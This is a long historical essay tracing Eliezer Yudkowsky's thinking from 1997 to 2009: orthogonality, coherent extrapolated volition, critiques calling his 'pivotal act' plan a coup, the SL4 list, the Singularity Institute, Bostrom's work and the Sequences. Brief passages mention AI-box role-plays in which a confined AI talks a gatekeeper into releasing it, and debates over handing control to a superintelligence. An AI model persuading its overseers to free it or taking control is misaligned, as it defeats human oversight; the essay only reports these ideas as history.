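In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, another of the 2008 essays, Yudkowsky traced the final break to a science fiction story he was trying to write. The story needed a device that forced a particular outcome to happen. The device had no mind, but it would steer earlier events to bring the outcome about. He had already been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, which produces intricate results without thinking. The device gave him a third example, and he saw that all three were "optimization processes", his term for things that squeeze the future into a narrow region of what is possible.

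On this view, intelligence is skill at reaching goals, and it doesn't determine which goals a mind has. A chess program, for example, looks ahead through the possible moves, scores the positions they lead to, and plays the move with the best score. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the same program will search just as deeply for ways to lose, and making it search deeper won't change that goal.

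Yudkowsky then re-examined the AI he had planned in 1997 and concluded that it would "definitely, no two ways about it" have wiped out humanity. He thought that, to the extent the design was coherent, the AI would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. A machine that had yet to discover its true purpose would keep collecting tools because they are useful for almost any purpose, and if it never discovered one, it would have no reason to stop.

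The chess program is limited evidence because it has a separate score that a programmer can edit, and a mind that learns may have no such part. TsviBT (2024), in *TsviBT's Shortform*, argues that a highly capable mind must have a source of knowledge, that such a source involves deep change, and that so much change exerts strong forces on everything in the mind, which would include its goals. Suppose an AI starts out wanting people to be happy. As it learns more about brains and lives, it has to work out what "happy" covers, and its goal will change with the answer. Today's leading systems acquire their knowledge and whatever goals they have through the same training, so nobody can simply insert a goal and leave it there.

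I think this is the best objection to the second step. It brings back a claim from the 1998 argument, that goals would not survive so much rewriting.

But it gives no reason to expect the changes to lead towards kindness. That would require moral truths that motivate any mind that learns them, which the early argument assumed without justification. If learning does reshape goals, the task Yudkowsky set himself becomes harder, because good goals could drift as easily as bad ones.

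Another objection is that a machine without a mind can't really want anything. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters*, an essay from November 2026, criticises Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares for treating whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win as a question of vocabulary. The essay argues that whether an AI really wants things affects what it will do. That doesn't seem to be true in chess, where anyone can predict that Stockfish will punish a blunder without deciding whether it has desires.

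### What he remembered and what he wrote at the time

Yudkowsky warned readers of the 2008 essays not to rely on his chronology. He couldn't stand rereading his old writing, people who had been there had already corrected him once, and he wasn't sure in what order things had happened, "let alone what year".

Yudkowsky remembered the content of his early views well. In 2008 he recalled that when he met the idea of an intelligence explosion, he knew at once what he would do with the rest of his life. He had told the Extropians the same in September 1998. He also recalled arguing that a meaningless universe cancels out of the calculation, and *Singularity Analysis* contains that argument. The 1998 essay also contains another view he recalled, that the experience of pleasure was one of the best candidates for something good in itself.

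The 2008 essay is less faithful to the tone of his early writing. In it, his younger self replies to people who predict extinction that they must think extinction is the right outcome, "even though we see no reason why this should be the case". In September 1998 he gave a reason, efficiency, and said he was willing to accept the result. The essay describes his views of 1997, so both may be accurate. But it doesn't show how calmly he had written about the death of everyone he loved.

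He also remembered his 2001 self as recommending Friendly AI "just to be sure". This fits the *Principles*, where he still thought a superintelligence would probably be ethical. It fits *Creating Friendly AI* less well, because he wrote there that the future of humanity was at stake and that the first version must not contain any error people couldn't recover from. He may have been cautious, as an engineer would be, about a danger he only half believed in.

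The dates are harder to reconcile. In 2004 he wrote that he had made a huge mistake about morality at sixteen and had not acknowledged the problem until he was twenty. *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a wiki biography, gives his birth date as 11 September 1979, so he was twenty from September 1999 to September 2000. The 2008 essays put the decisive moment after a paper he wrote in 2002, and LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* puts it in 2003. The accounts are consistent if the change came in stages. In 1998 he conceded that an ethical superintelligence might kill everyone. Around 2000 he began to think that someone had to design its goals. In 2002 or 2003 he concluded that a superintelligence without goals designed in this way would certainly be lethal.

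The last stage changed his plans. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he wrote that he had needed to stop and say "I'm not ready." He had realised he could do everything he was supposed to and still die, because a problem's difficulty doesn't depend on anyone's effort or good intentions. (GreaterWrong (2008), another site that displays LessWrong's posts, dates this essay to 30 September and *My Naturalistic Awakening* to 25 September.) He placed the realisation in late 2002. One reader quoted a message Yudkowsky wrote on 9 December 2002 and asked whether it came before or after. The quoted passage shows no sign of a recent shock. In it, he wrote that he would welcome research on enhancing human intelligence, but that it would need at least $100 million a year and nobody was offering the money, while computers kept getting faster.

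Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected to the new plan in the comments. He argued that making AI Friendly would take longer than making it powerful, so a group that insisted on making it Friendly first would probably lose the race and have no effect on the future. He also doubted that anyone could solve the problem without a concrete AI design to work on. Yudkowsky answered that making AI Friendly and making it powerful were one task, because doing the right thing isn't a module that someone can add at the end. Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, saw no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. That is a good reason not to build a dangerous AI, but it doesn't answer Legg's worry that a less careful group would build one anyway.

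Another comment asked how much such large mistakes had lowered Yudkowsky's confidence in his current views. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the same issue and gives evidence that he made dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions at each stage of his career. This record is a reason to discount his certainty, but it isn't evidence against the argument that intelligence doesn't determine goals, since anyone can examine that argument without trusting him.

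### Coherent extrapolated volition

If a superintelligence won't find the right goals by itself, someone has to decide what it should do. Yudkowsky gave his answer in May 2004, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He thought choosing a goal was easier than building an AI that would keep to any intended goal at all. An AI trained to make humans smile, for instance, might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

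His proposal starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him the box he asked for wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's *decision* and box B his *volition*, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

Extrapolating a person's volition means working out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the person they wished to be. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. In fact he hates Steve, though he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he felt less hatred, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

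The word "coherent" is about how the AI should handle the wishes of many people like Fred. Suppose a village of a hundred people votes 60 to 40 to dig a well in the north field, because most of them think the water there is cleaner. In fact that water is poisonous, and the water in the south field is safe. Everyone wants safe water, so once the AI corrects this mistake in its model of the villagers, all hundred would choose the south field, and the AI can act on that choice. The villagers also disagree about whether to hold their festival in spring or autumn. If they would still disagree after learning more, the AI should leave that choice to them.

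Yudkowsky wrote that, in this scheme, a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%. He also wanted the AI to be much readier to prevent things than to impose them. For example, if our distant future selves were likely to value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. He wanted the AI to shut down safely if humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate.

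The plan also had what Yudkowsky called an escape hatch, since he was not trying to write humanity's final constitution. The AI would first work out what people would want, and if they wouldn't want such an AI, it would replace itself with something else or switch itself off. He thought this was safer than giving the AI a list of moral principles, because people who proposed such lists never seemed to ask what would happen if they had chosen the wrong ones.

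The escape hatch works only if the first extrapolation is roughly right. Yudkowsky acknowledged that different starting definitions might lead to different final answers, in which case the programmers' choice would shape everything that followed. He also said the problems he was still working on might be impossible or badly defined. Part of the essay was obsolete within two days, but he left the old text in and noted that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

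### Whether anyone had agreed to it

Holly Elmore, who founded and runs the campaign group PauseAI US, objects that Yudkowsky's plan was to remake the world without asking anyone. On Liron Shapira's podcast Doom Debates in 2026, she said he had never reflected on whether it was acceptable to "usurp the entire world by making the singularity". She called the plan a coup, because he wanted his own team to build an AI and then use it for a "pivotal act", a single drastic action that would permanently change the world's situation, such as preventing everyone else from building a dangerous AI.

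Shapira, who volunteers for Elmore's organisation, replied that coherent extrapolated volition already had consent built into it, and that he thought Yudkowsky would probably have involved more people as the work advanced. Elmore answered that the evidence suggested otherwise, and asked when Yudkowsky would have started involving them.

The 2004 essay gives Shapira some support. Under the heading "Avoid hijacking the destiny of humankind", Yudkowsky wrote that the programmers were ordinary people who deserved no larger vote than anyone else. In a comment under *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he compared his proposal to dividing a pie into equal shares, which is not morally equivalent to seizing the whole pie. Elmore's complaint, though, is about who gets to do the dividing. The plan infers people's consent from a prediction of what they would say, without asking them, and the AI makes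 that prediction after somebody has switched it on.

Yudkowsky accepted this point for dealings between people. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, he wrote, that settles it, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. People are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too fond of interfering. He thought different precautions applied to an AI, which might have neither fault. But Elmore's argument is stronger on this question, because the people who decide to launch the AI have both faults and would be acting on their own judgement of what humanity would approve.

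The same dispute over whether humanity should hand control to a benevolent superintelligence resumed in late 2026. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports this and says that the general public strongly rejects it. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, the writer Jack Despain Zhou (2026) recoils from the idea of telling a godlike and kind machine to arrange the universe as it sees fit. Yudkowsky's 1998 position also has followers. Torres (2026) reports in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics* that an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI argued that people should accept their fate if a worthy successor harvested their atoms, and that Musk fired him.

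Yudkowsky's answer to the demand for consent was that waiting for it might be fatal. In 2004 he expected careless groups to keep trying to build a self-improving AI, and faster computers to make it easier for them every year. If he was right, holding back would have left the decision to whoever was least careful rather than to humanity. Elmore's alternative is to stop everyone, so that societies can deliberate democratically before anyone goes further. In 2001 Yudkowsky had considered stopping and rejected it. The table of contents of *Creating Friendly AI* marks both regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign.

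## From mailing lists to organisations, 1998 to 2005

Yudkowsky still wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. He needed money, programmers and computers, but the Extropians list offered mostly conversation. On 5 April 1999 he used it to announce a new list for "Singularitarians", people working to bring the Singularity about. In *LIST*, Yudkowsky (1999) praised the Extropians at their best as extremely intelligent people "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock". He also reported three recurring complaints: members talked too little about what to do now, none of the people talking had the resources to do anything, and there were too many poor posts.

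### The Singularitarian list

Yudkowsky's remedy was to approve each subscription himself. Applicants he didn't know had to send him a planned first post, a reason he should beg them to join, or an account of their skills and interests. He admitted that the standards weren't fair. The movement had many intelligent people but little money, so he expected to let in "any random millionaire" with a slight interest, while poor enthusiasts had to meet the strictest standards of intelligence and manners. Four days later, Yudkowsky (1999) explained in *Singularitarians policy* that members who only wanted to read were welcome.

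Yudkowsky also limited how long people could argue. If someone posted an article, another member could respond and the author could answer, but the exchange ended there. Anyone who wanted to go on had to move to the Extropians list or write a counter-article of equal quality and post it at least a week after the first. Members could use a special tag to object to an error of reasoning, preferably naming the fallacy. He also wanted a vote showing at least 80% support before anyone spoke for Singularitarians as a group.

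The charter ruled out discussion of philosophy, ethics, morality and whether a future was "desirable in principle". Members could briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal for immediate action, but had to take anything more general back to the Extropians. Such a rule saves time for people who agree on a goal, but makes it hard for them to find out if the goal is wrong. Seven months earlier, Yudkowsky had told the Extropians that superhuman minds might take people apart for their atoms, a message that would have been off topic on his own list.

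The charter gives the launch date as "Sunday, March 11th, 1999", and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* repeats the March date. But 11 March 1999 was a Thursday. The announcement included a request not to post until 11 April, a Sunday, so "March" must be a mistake.

### SL4

Yudkowsky's next list, SL4, allowed discussion of the questions that the Singularitarian charter excluded. Its name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale he devised in 1999 to measure how much of the future a person can take calmly.

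| Level | Examples of what no longer shocks | Typical person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The technology of the present day | The average person |
| 1 | Virtual reality, living to a hundred | A reader of *Wired* |
| 2 | Medical immortality, travel between planets | A science fiction fan |
| 3 | Nanotechnology, human-level AI, uploading | An Extropian |
| 4 | The Singularity, minds far beyond ours | A Singularitarian |

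Yudkowsky's rule of thumb was that people can take in ideas one level above their own, but ideas from higher up frighten them. Someone just getting used to virtual reality might listen to a case for medical immortality but recoil from uploading. In October 2000 he complained that nearly everyone was using the levels to describe what fascinated people, when he had meant them to describe what people could consider "without turning a hair". By that measure, he joked, New Agers were at about level −3, because pyramids still impressed them.

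The name helped filter members, because newcomers could tell from it that people on the list would not stop to defend the basic idea of the Singularity. This spared experienced members a lot of repetition. But being calm about an idea is not evidence of having judged it well, and some people are shocked by a proposal because they have noticed what is wrong with it. In 1998 Yudkowsky was calm about humanity dying to create something better, which would have scored very high on his scale.

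SL4 was in use from February 2000. On 12 March a subscriber passed on a *Washington Post* story about Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who feared that new technologies could cause something like human extinction within two generations. On 2 April the head of a software company replied, proposing "social automation" as the answer and giving a telephone secretary service as a working example.

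SL4 had moderators, and Yudkowsky described it in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (2002) as a "topic focus" list and not a "free speech" list. In November 2000, when someone proposed that newcomers to the Extropians list should give their physical addresses, he had replied that barriers to entry would kill the list, since its main use was as a meeting place for futurists. He wanted moderators to use their power less reluctantly and to check each newcomer's first five messages, instead of vetting the people themselves as he had on the Singularitarian list.

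SL4's members first met in a live chat room on 9 February 2002, on a server that the Extropy Institute lent them. By the end of the year the chats were monthly and ran on SL4's own server. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Annual SL4 CHAT*, promised that the New Year's Day chat would be "twice as intelligent" as usual. He also recruited several people for AI-box role-plays, in which he played a confined AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into letting it out.

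Much of the discussion on the list was about how to build an AI and what it would do. In autumn 2000 Yudkowsky and Ben Goertzel, who was then developing an AI system called Webmind, exchanged comments there on Friendly AI. Other messages were much more speculative. *Paths to the Singularity*, an essay from January 2002, suggested that a superhuman entity might turn the Sun into a neutron star to get faster computing hardware. The author declined to predict what such an entity would do because that would depend on its motives, which was also the difficulty behind Friendly AI.

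SL4 declined slowly. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky often showed annoyance that others couldn't think in ways he considered obviously rational, tried to teach them Bayes' theorem, and then went largely quiet to work on AI. But in June 2006 he was still arguing there with the AI researcher Bill Hibbard about whether people could train an AI safely through examples and rewards. The list was still in use in February 2009, when Riikonen (2009) posted *Google, NASA and Kurzweil to found "Singularity University"* and asked members what they knew about the new school.

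By then the group blog Overcoming Bias had drawn much of the discussion away from SL4. Readers could comment there without subscribing, and at least one person chose it over SL4 for that reason. Former members remembered SL4 as repetitive, a common problem on lists where old messages quickly drop out of sight. In 2011 a subscriber proposed closing SL4, pointing out that LessWrong was about a thousand times as active.

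### *The Plan to Singularity*

In June 1999, when the Extropians were preparing a timeline of the future for their conference, Yudkowsky told them that he was working on a plan for getting from the software industry of the day to a superhuman AI. He wrote that a futurist "sees possibilities", while a Singularitarian "sees goals". On 1 January 2000 he posted the finished plan to the Singularitarian and Extropian mailing lists and a third list.

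Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, proposed building a "seed AI". This would be a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, use the extra intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it is superhuman. He set 2010 as the target and preferred 2005. He stressed that these were not the most likely dates. They were deadlines for getting ahead of the nanotechnological war he feared. The main steps were:

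1. Volunteers write the core of the AI as open-source software, which anyone can read and improve, because a mind is too complex for any one project with a realistic budget.
2. Companies use the core for something mundane and profitable, such as finding bugs in other software.
3. The profits create an AI industry, which puts more programmers and computing power into improving the shared core.
4. A smaller team uses the improved tools to complete the seed AI and runs it on rented supercomputers.

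Yudkowsky chose programming for the second step because people are bad at it. The brain has a visual cortex but nothing similar for code, so he compared a human programmer to a blind painter. A machine could have the missing part. He also noted that information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States, so even a modest saving would be worth a lot.

That was a good choice of market, since AI systems now write a great deal of software and earn a lot of money doing it. But they learned to do so from enormous amounts of text and code, whereas Yudkowsky thought a seed AI would take "a tremendous amount of original, brilliant coding". The deadline was also wrong, since 2010 passed without a superintelligence or a war fought with nanotechnology.

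The plan also included a strategy for publicity. Yudkowsky wanted internet tycoons and programmers to hear the full case for the Singularity, but hoped that politicians would not interfere and that there would be "no fad television programs" about it. He doubted that this was possible, because someone else would spread the idea if Singularitarians didn't. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, he predicted "a madhouse" if the Singularity took place in public. He had already given up on running the final program on computers all over the internet, because he feared it would be a target for regulators and protesters.

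He wanted Singularitarians to oppose any regulation of AI development, and to evade it if it passed. He thought a few conceivable laws might force the project to move to Australia or even China. By 2023 he was publicly campaigning to halt the development of advanced AI.

### The Singularity Institute

The plan called for a nonprofit organisation because work goes faster when people do it full-time, supercomputers cost money to rent, and donors like a tax deduction. Yudkowsky expected to begin with one or two developers and eventually to get most of the money from Silicon Valley millionaires. He didn't count on small gifts, because even charities that ask for them typically get 80% of their funds from a few large donors.

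Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, who later took the name Sabine Atkins. The couple provided the first funding. Brian Atkins was an internet entrepreneur, the kind of supporter that the Singularitarian charter, written fifteen months earlier, was meant to attract.

Five weeks later Yudkowsky declared large parts of his plan obsolete. He now thought a seed AI might need far fewer resources, so a private research team could design it in three stages without any AI industry. The institute also had no plans to develop it as open-source software. The new plan suited an organisation with almost no staff, but outsiders would no longer be able to inspect and correct the code as the team wrote it.

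The institute remained small for years. Timelines Wiki records that it began to accept donations in April 2001, after gaining tax-exempt status. In July 2001 it started work on Flare, a programming language that the plan had called for, but it cancelled the project in 2003. In April 2003, Yudkowsky told SL4 that the institute needed bright programmers and an executive director. Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004, more than three and a half years after the founding, and in February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. A fund-raising drive began in December 2005, with donations matched up to $100,000. Three years earlier, Yudkowsky had thought that research on enhancing human intelligence would need $100 million a year.

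On its tax filings for 2000 to 2006, the institute stated its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It can't have filed the return for 2000 before 2001, and by then Yudkowsky had done much of his work on Friendly AI, so the filings don't show that the founders put safety first from the start. The opening of Yudkowsky's plan, written a few months before the founding, treats nanotechnology as the main threat to humanity and calls for an AI that will improve itself until "it can decide what to do next".

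The evidence fits a gradual change of purpose over the institute's first year, but later summaries place the change too early. Timelines Wiki describes the September 2000 version of Yudkowsky's technical design, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, as explaining how an AI could improve itself without departing from its human-aligned goals. In October, however, he wrote that the section on Friendly AI was "not-yet-published", and the first version of *Creating Friendly AI* came out the following April.

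Singularitarians who accepted the new purpose remained as eager for the Singularity as before. In *Singularitarian FAQ*, Worley wanted it "as soon as possible and as safely as possible". He thought that an AI built at the time would very probably turn out dumb, evil or otherwise unFriendly, and gave the example of one that is told to love its creator and turns the universe into copies of him. But he expected the danger to decrease within a few years, because the research that brought the Singularity closer would also make it safer. That holds only if the people who make AI more powerful also make it safe. A company that worked only on making AI more powerful would bring the Singularity closer and make it more dangerous.

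This possibility became more important over time. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute's mission changed between 2000 and 2012 from creating friendly AI to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI. The institute changed the purpose on its tax filings in 2007. The new aim gave it a reason to care about every AI project in the world, not only its own.

### The academic route

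Nick Bostrom started in the same discussions and went into academia. He and Yudkowsky were both on the guest list when Robin Hanson organised an online debate about Vinge's idea of the Singularity. The 34 names listed in Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* also include I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson.

Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998, though Hughes dates it to 1997. Bostrom writes that they wanted to make room for people who weren't libertarians and to develop a more mature and academically respectable form of transhumanism. The association started a peer-reviewed journal, later called the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*.

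In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom argued that superhuman AI could arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. He estimated the brain's computing power at roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second, using much the same method as the Extropians' FAQ but assuming 5,000 connections per neuron and 100 signals a second of about 5 bits each. Moravec had reached a lower figure, 10¹⁴, by estimating the computing needed to do the retina's job and scaling up to the whole brain. Bostrom expected that, if computers kept improving at the usual rate, the fastest would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

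Bostrom was right about the hardware. Supercomputers passed 10¹⁴ operations a second in 2005 and 10¹⁷ in 2018. For the software, he thought neuroscientists might learn enough about the brain for engineers to copy the way it learns. Artificial neural networks did turn out to be the successful approach, but researchers developed them mostly by experiment, with little detailed copying of the brain. In a postscript, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

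Bostrom's next major paper in this field, *Existential Risks* (2002), gave the field its central term. It defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Bostrom thought there had probably been no significant risks of this kind before the mid-twentieth century, apart from comet or asteroid impacts. He counted the first atomic bomb test as the first human-made existential risk because some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That was in fact impossible, but a risk, in his sense, depends on what people have reason to believe at the time.

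He sorted the possible disasters into four groups:

- *bangs*, in which intelligent life dies out suddenly, through an accident or a deliberate act;
- *crunches*, in which humanity survives but can never develop into something posthuman;
- *shrieks*, in which some form of posthumanity arises but achieves only a small part of what was possible;
- *whimpers*, in which a posthuman civilisation develops but gradually loses what made it valuable.

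Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence among his bangs. In his example, people ask the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. He placed this beside nuclear war and engineered disease, which let readers compare AI with dangers they already took seriously. Under his definition, a peaceful and happy civilisation that could never become posthuman would count as a crunch. Critics later objected that someone who doesn't share the transhumanists' hopes has little reason to class this with extinction.

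Bostrom next weighed safety against speed in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He accepted that delaying expansion into space would forgo enormous numbers of happy lives. But if a civilisation spread across the stars would last a billion years, arriving ten million years late would lose 1% of its value, the same average loss as raising the chance of extinction by one percentage point. A delay of a few decades would lose far less, so he concluded that someone who wants as much happiness as possible should put safety far ahead of speed.

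This is a much more general reason for caution than any that Yudkowsky had given by 2001. It depends on counting people who don't exist yet. Bostrom acknowledged that someone who cares only about people now alive has more reason to hurry, since most of them will die of old age if new technology comes late. Yudkowsky had made that argument when he wrote about his grandparents.

Bostrom came closest to Yudkowsky's work in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which cited *Creating Friendly AI*. He warned that a superintelligence whose top goal is making paperclips might turn the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. He concluded that a superintelligence's designers should give it a friendly top goal from the start. He also agreed with Yudkowsky that superintelligence should arrive before nanotechnology, because it might protect people from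 nanotechnology's dangers. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive both.

In 2005 Bostrom became the founding director of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. Its early researchers included Anders Sandberg, from the Extropians list, and they could publish as Oxford academics. They could study AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and ask whether a posthuman future was desirable, a question Yudkowsky had banned from the Singularitarian list. But the institute's philosophers could not build a superintelligence themselves, so they had to persuade other people to build one safely.

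The Singularity Institute could commit itself to one conclusion and spend all its money on it. It could employ Yudkowsky, who had no degree, and publish a book-length work without peer review. But AI researchers and officials had little reason to read what it published. The academic route wasn't fully independent of the movement at first, since *Existential Risks* appeared in the transhumanists' own journal.

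The two groups helped each other from early on. The Singularity Institute sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's conferences in 2004 and 2005. Yudkowsky also wrote two chapters, one on AI and one on biases in people's judgement of risk, for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Drafts of these chapters had started the argument with Hibbard on SL4. Around 2010, Dai described LessWrong in *everything-list and the Singularity* as a site that Bostrom's institute sponsored and Yudkowsky effectively "owned".

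## Why a warning about AI became a programme for teaching rationality

By 2003 Yudkowsky was sure that a carelessly built superintelligence would kill everyone, but few people on SL4 could follow the argument to his satisfaction. He blamed errors that people make about all kinds of subjects, and decided to correct those first. According to LessWrong's history page, he went quiet on SL4, made less progress on AI than he wanted, and then set out to teach the reasoning skills that AI safety research needs. He hoped to build a self-sustaining culture that would let him return to research while still finding and training new researchers.

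To accept Yudkowsky's case about AI, listeners have to care far more about a billion deaths than about a thousand, although the two can feel much the same. They also have to judge a claim that sounds like science fiction on its evidence, imagine a mind without human motives, and act on a probability well short of certainty. A mistake on any of these points is enough to make them reject it, and none of the mistakes is about computers. Yudkowsky told an interviewer in 2011 that saving the world through AI research couldn't compete with a "Society for Treating Rare Diseases in Cute Kittens" until people knew about such errors.

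This diagnosis assumes that Yudkowsky's conclusion was right and that people who rejected it had reasoned badly. Some of them had good reasons. Shane Legg's worry that a less careful group would build advanced AI first didn't come from any obvious bias. Robin Hanson knew the research on bias well and remained unconvinced after debating Yudkowsky at length in 2008.

### Whether the teaching was recruitment

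Some critics think the lessons in rationality were meant from the start to recruit people to the AI cause. Yudkowsky's writings from the time partly support this view.

The earliest is Yudkowsky's *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem*, a web essay from 2003. An early member of SL4 recalls that Yudkowsky wrote it out of frustration after the member failed at some basic Bayesian reasoning. This fits the essay's opening, where Yudkowsky says he had tried to teach the subject and found the existing explanations too abstract. He jokes about a "Bayesian Conspiracy" and tells readers that they will soon be "one of us", but his main example is about medicine. The notes at the end are more closely related to AI. There he recommends, as further reading on bias, his own forthcoming book chapter on how people misjudge global risks. A copy from about 2010 ends with an appeal for donations to the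 Singularity Institute.

By December 2007 he was making the connection openly. *The penultimate book of rationality* (2018), a reader's summary of his essays on ethics, explains that he had to write about evolution, fragile purposes and runaway enthusiasm for an idea to make one point about Friendly AI. His point was that people who propose an "amazingly simple utility function" for it, meaning a single short rule for scoring outcomes, leave out most of what they care about.

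In early 2009 Yudkowsky kept AI and rationality apart for a while. *Timeline of the rationality community* mentions a ban on discussing the Singularity Institute and Friendly AI when LessWrong opened. But in March he wrote on the site that many causes would find more supporters if people were more rational, and that LessWrong made little secret of this purpose. Two years later he reported that the institute had grown faster and attracted more interesting people since he began explaining the basics.

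The critics are right that AI was the motive and that Yudkowsky wanted recruits. But he stated both publicly, and he taught methods that readers could use against his own arguments. For example, he taught that every added detail makes a story less likely, which is a reason to doubt any long and specific story about how superintelligence will arrive.

### Overcoming Bias

Yudkowsky published most of this teaching on Overcoming Bias, the group blog that Hanson started. Its first post seems to date from 20 November 2006. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute sponsored the blog, according to *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Bostrom, the institute's director, was one of 21 contributors on an early version of the site. At least five of the 21 had been on the Extropians list: Hanson, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Finney and Sandberg. Others, such as the economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz, who studied prediction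 markets, and the Oxford philosophers Guy Kahane and Rebecca Roache, came from outside that circle. Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts.

The two had different aims. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, wanted to explain why people believe what they do, and often concluded that they were after something other than the truth. He suggested, for example, that academia mainly produces prestige, with knowledge as a by-product. If he is right, lessons about bias won't change professors much, because they are already getting what they want. Changing what institutions reward would work better. Hanson's betting markets were meant to do this by paying people who turned out to be right.

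Yudkowsky wanted to improve how individuals reason. This focus makes sense for the problem he cared about, because a programmer about to switch on a superintelligence may have no market to correct a mistake and no chance to learn from it. But his approach requires people to change habits of thought they can barely notice, while Hanson's does not require people to change how they think.

In February 2009 Yudkowsky discussed the future of Overcoming Bias and LessWrong with Hanson and "Nick", presumably Bostrom. Yudkowsky's essays became the starting material for LessWrong, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

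### What the Sequences teach

Readers call Yudkowsky's essays from these years the Sequences, because he arranged most of them in linked series. He posted almost every day for two years. In 2015 MIRI published them as an e-book in six parts. The announcement, *Rationality*, lists 333 essays from 2006 to 2009 and five older pieces from his website. Yudkowsky treated rationality as a skill from the beginning. LessWrong's *Less Wrong/Article summaries* summarises his first essay, "The Martial Art of Rationality", as saying that rationality is a technique to be trained.

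If a belief is a map, people should be able to use it to predict what they will observe. Suppose two people argue about whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is there to hear it. Both expect a recorder left in the forest to pick up vibrations, and both agree that nobody heard anything. They have the same map and disagree only about the word "sound". Yudkowsky's remedy is to stop using the word for a while. Once one person says "vibrations in the air" and the other says "an experience in someone's mind", they have nothing left to argue about. He saw words as tools for grouping things that are alike in useful ways, so a definition can't settle what the things themselves are like. The same remedy helps with AI, where people can ask what a machine will be able to do instead of whether it is "really" intelligent.

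Yudkowsky also taught that probability is a state of mind. Suppose a friend tosses a coin, looks at it and covers it with her hand. She is certain it shows heads, but you should still say 50%. The coin is the same for both of you, so the 50% describes your knowledge. On this view, people can give a probability to something that will happen only once or never, such as a nuclear war this century. The rival view, frequentism, defines probability as how often something happens over many trials, so it assigns no probability to an event that nobody can repeat. Yudkowsky needed the first view to give a probability that the first superintelligence would cause a disaster, because it can be built only once.

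People can test such probabilities for calibration. Of all the statements someone is 80% sure of, about 80% should be true. If only 30 out of 50 are, that person is overconfident. But calibration isn't enough, since someone who gives 50% to heads on every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but gives no useful information. A good forecaster also gives probabilities as far from 50% as the evidence allows.

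Many of the essays describe biases that psychologists had already named. One is scope insensitivity, the failure to care more when more is at stake. In a study Yudkowsky liked to cite, separate groups of people said they would pay an average of $80, $78 and $88 to save 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds respectively from drowning in oil ponds. Yudkowsky warned in 2007 that learning about biases can make people worse at reasoning, because it gives them new ways to dismiss arguments they dislike.

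Yudkowsky's essays on evolution prepare readers for his views on AI. Some biologists once expected predators to limit their own breeding so that their group wouldn't run out of prey. The biologist Michael Wade later tried to produce such restraint in flour beetles by repeatedly breeding from the groups with the fewest adults. The beetles evolved to eat one another's eggs and larvae rather than to have fewer young, which reduced the number of adults just as well. Yudkowsky thought people make the biologists' mistake when they give an AI a simple goal, such as making humans smile, and expect a pleasant result.

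Human values are a poor match for a simple goal. Natural selection favoured only the spread of genes, but it gave people many separate desires, such as those for friendship, music and fairness, which they pursue even when they use contraception to avoid having children. In 2009 Yudkowsky wrote a series about what a good future would contain. *Less Wrong/2009 Articles/Summaries*, by PeerInfinity, Unnamed and Wellthisisaninconvenience, summarises one of these essays as saying that a world with better rules, which people can understand and use to shape their own lives, may be better than a world with a deity to pray to.

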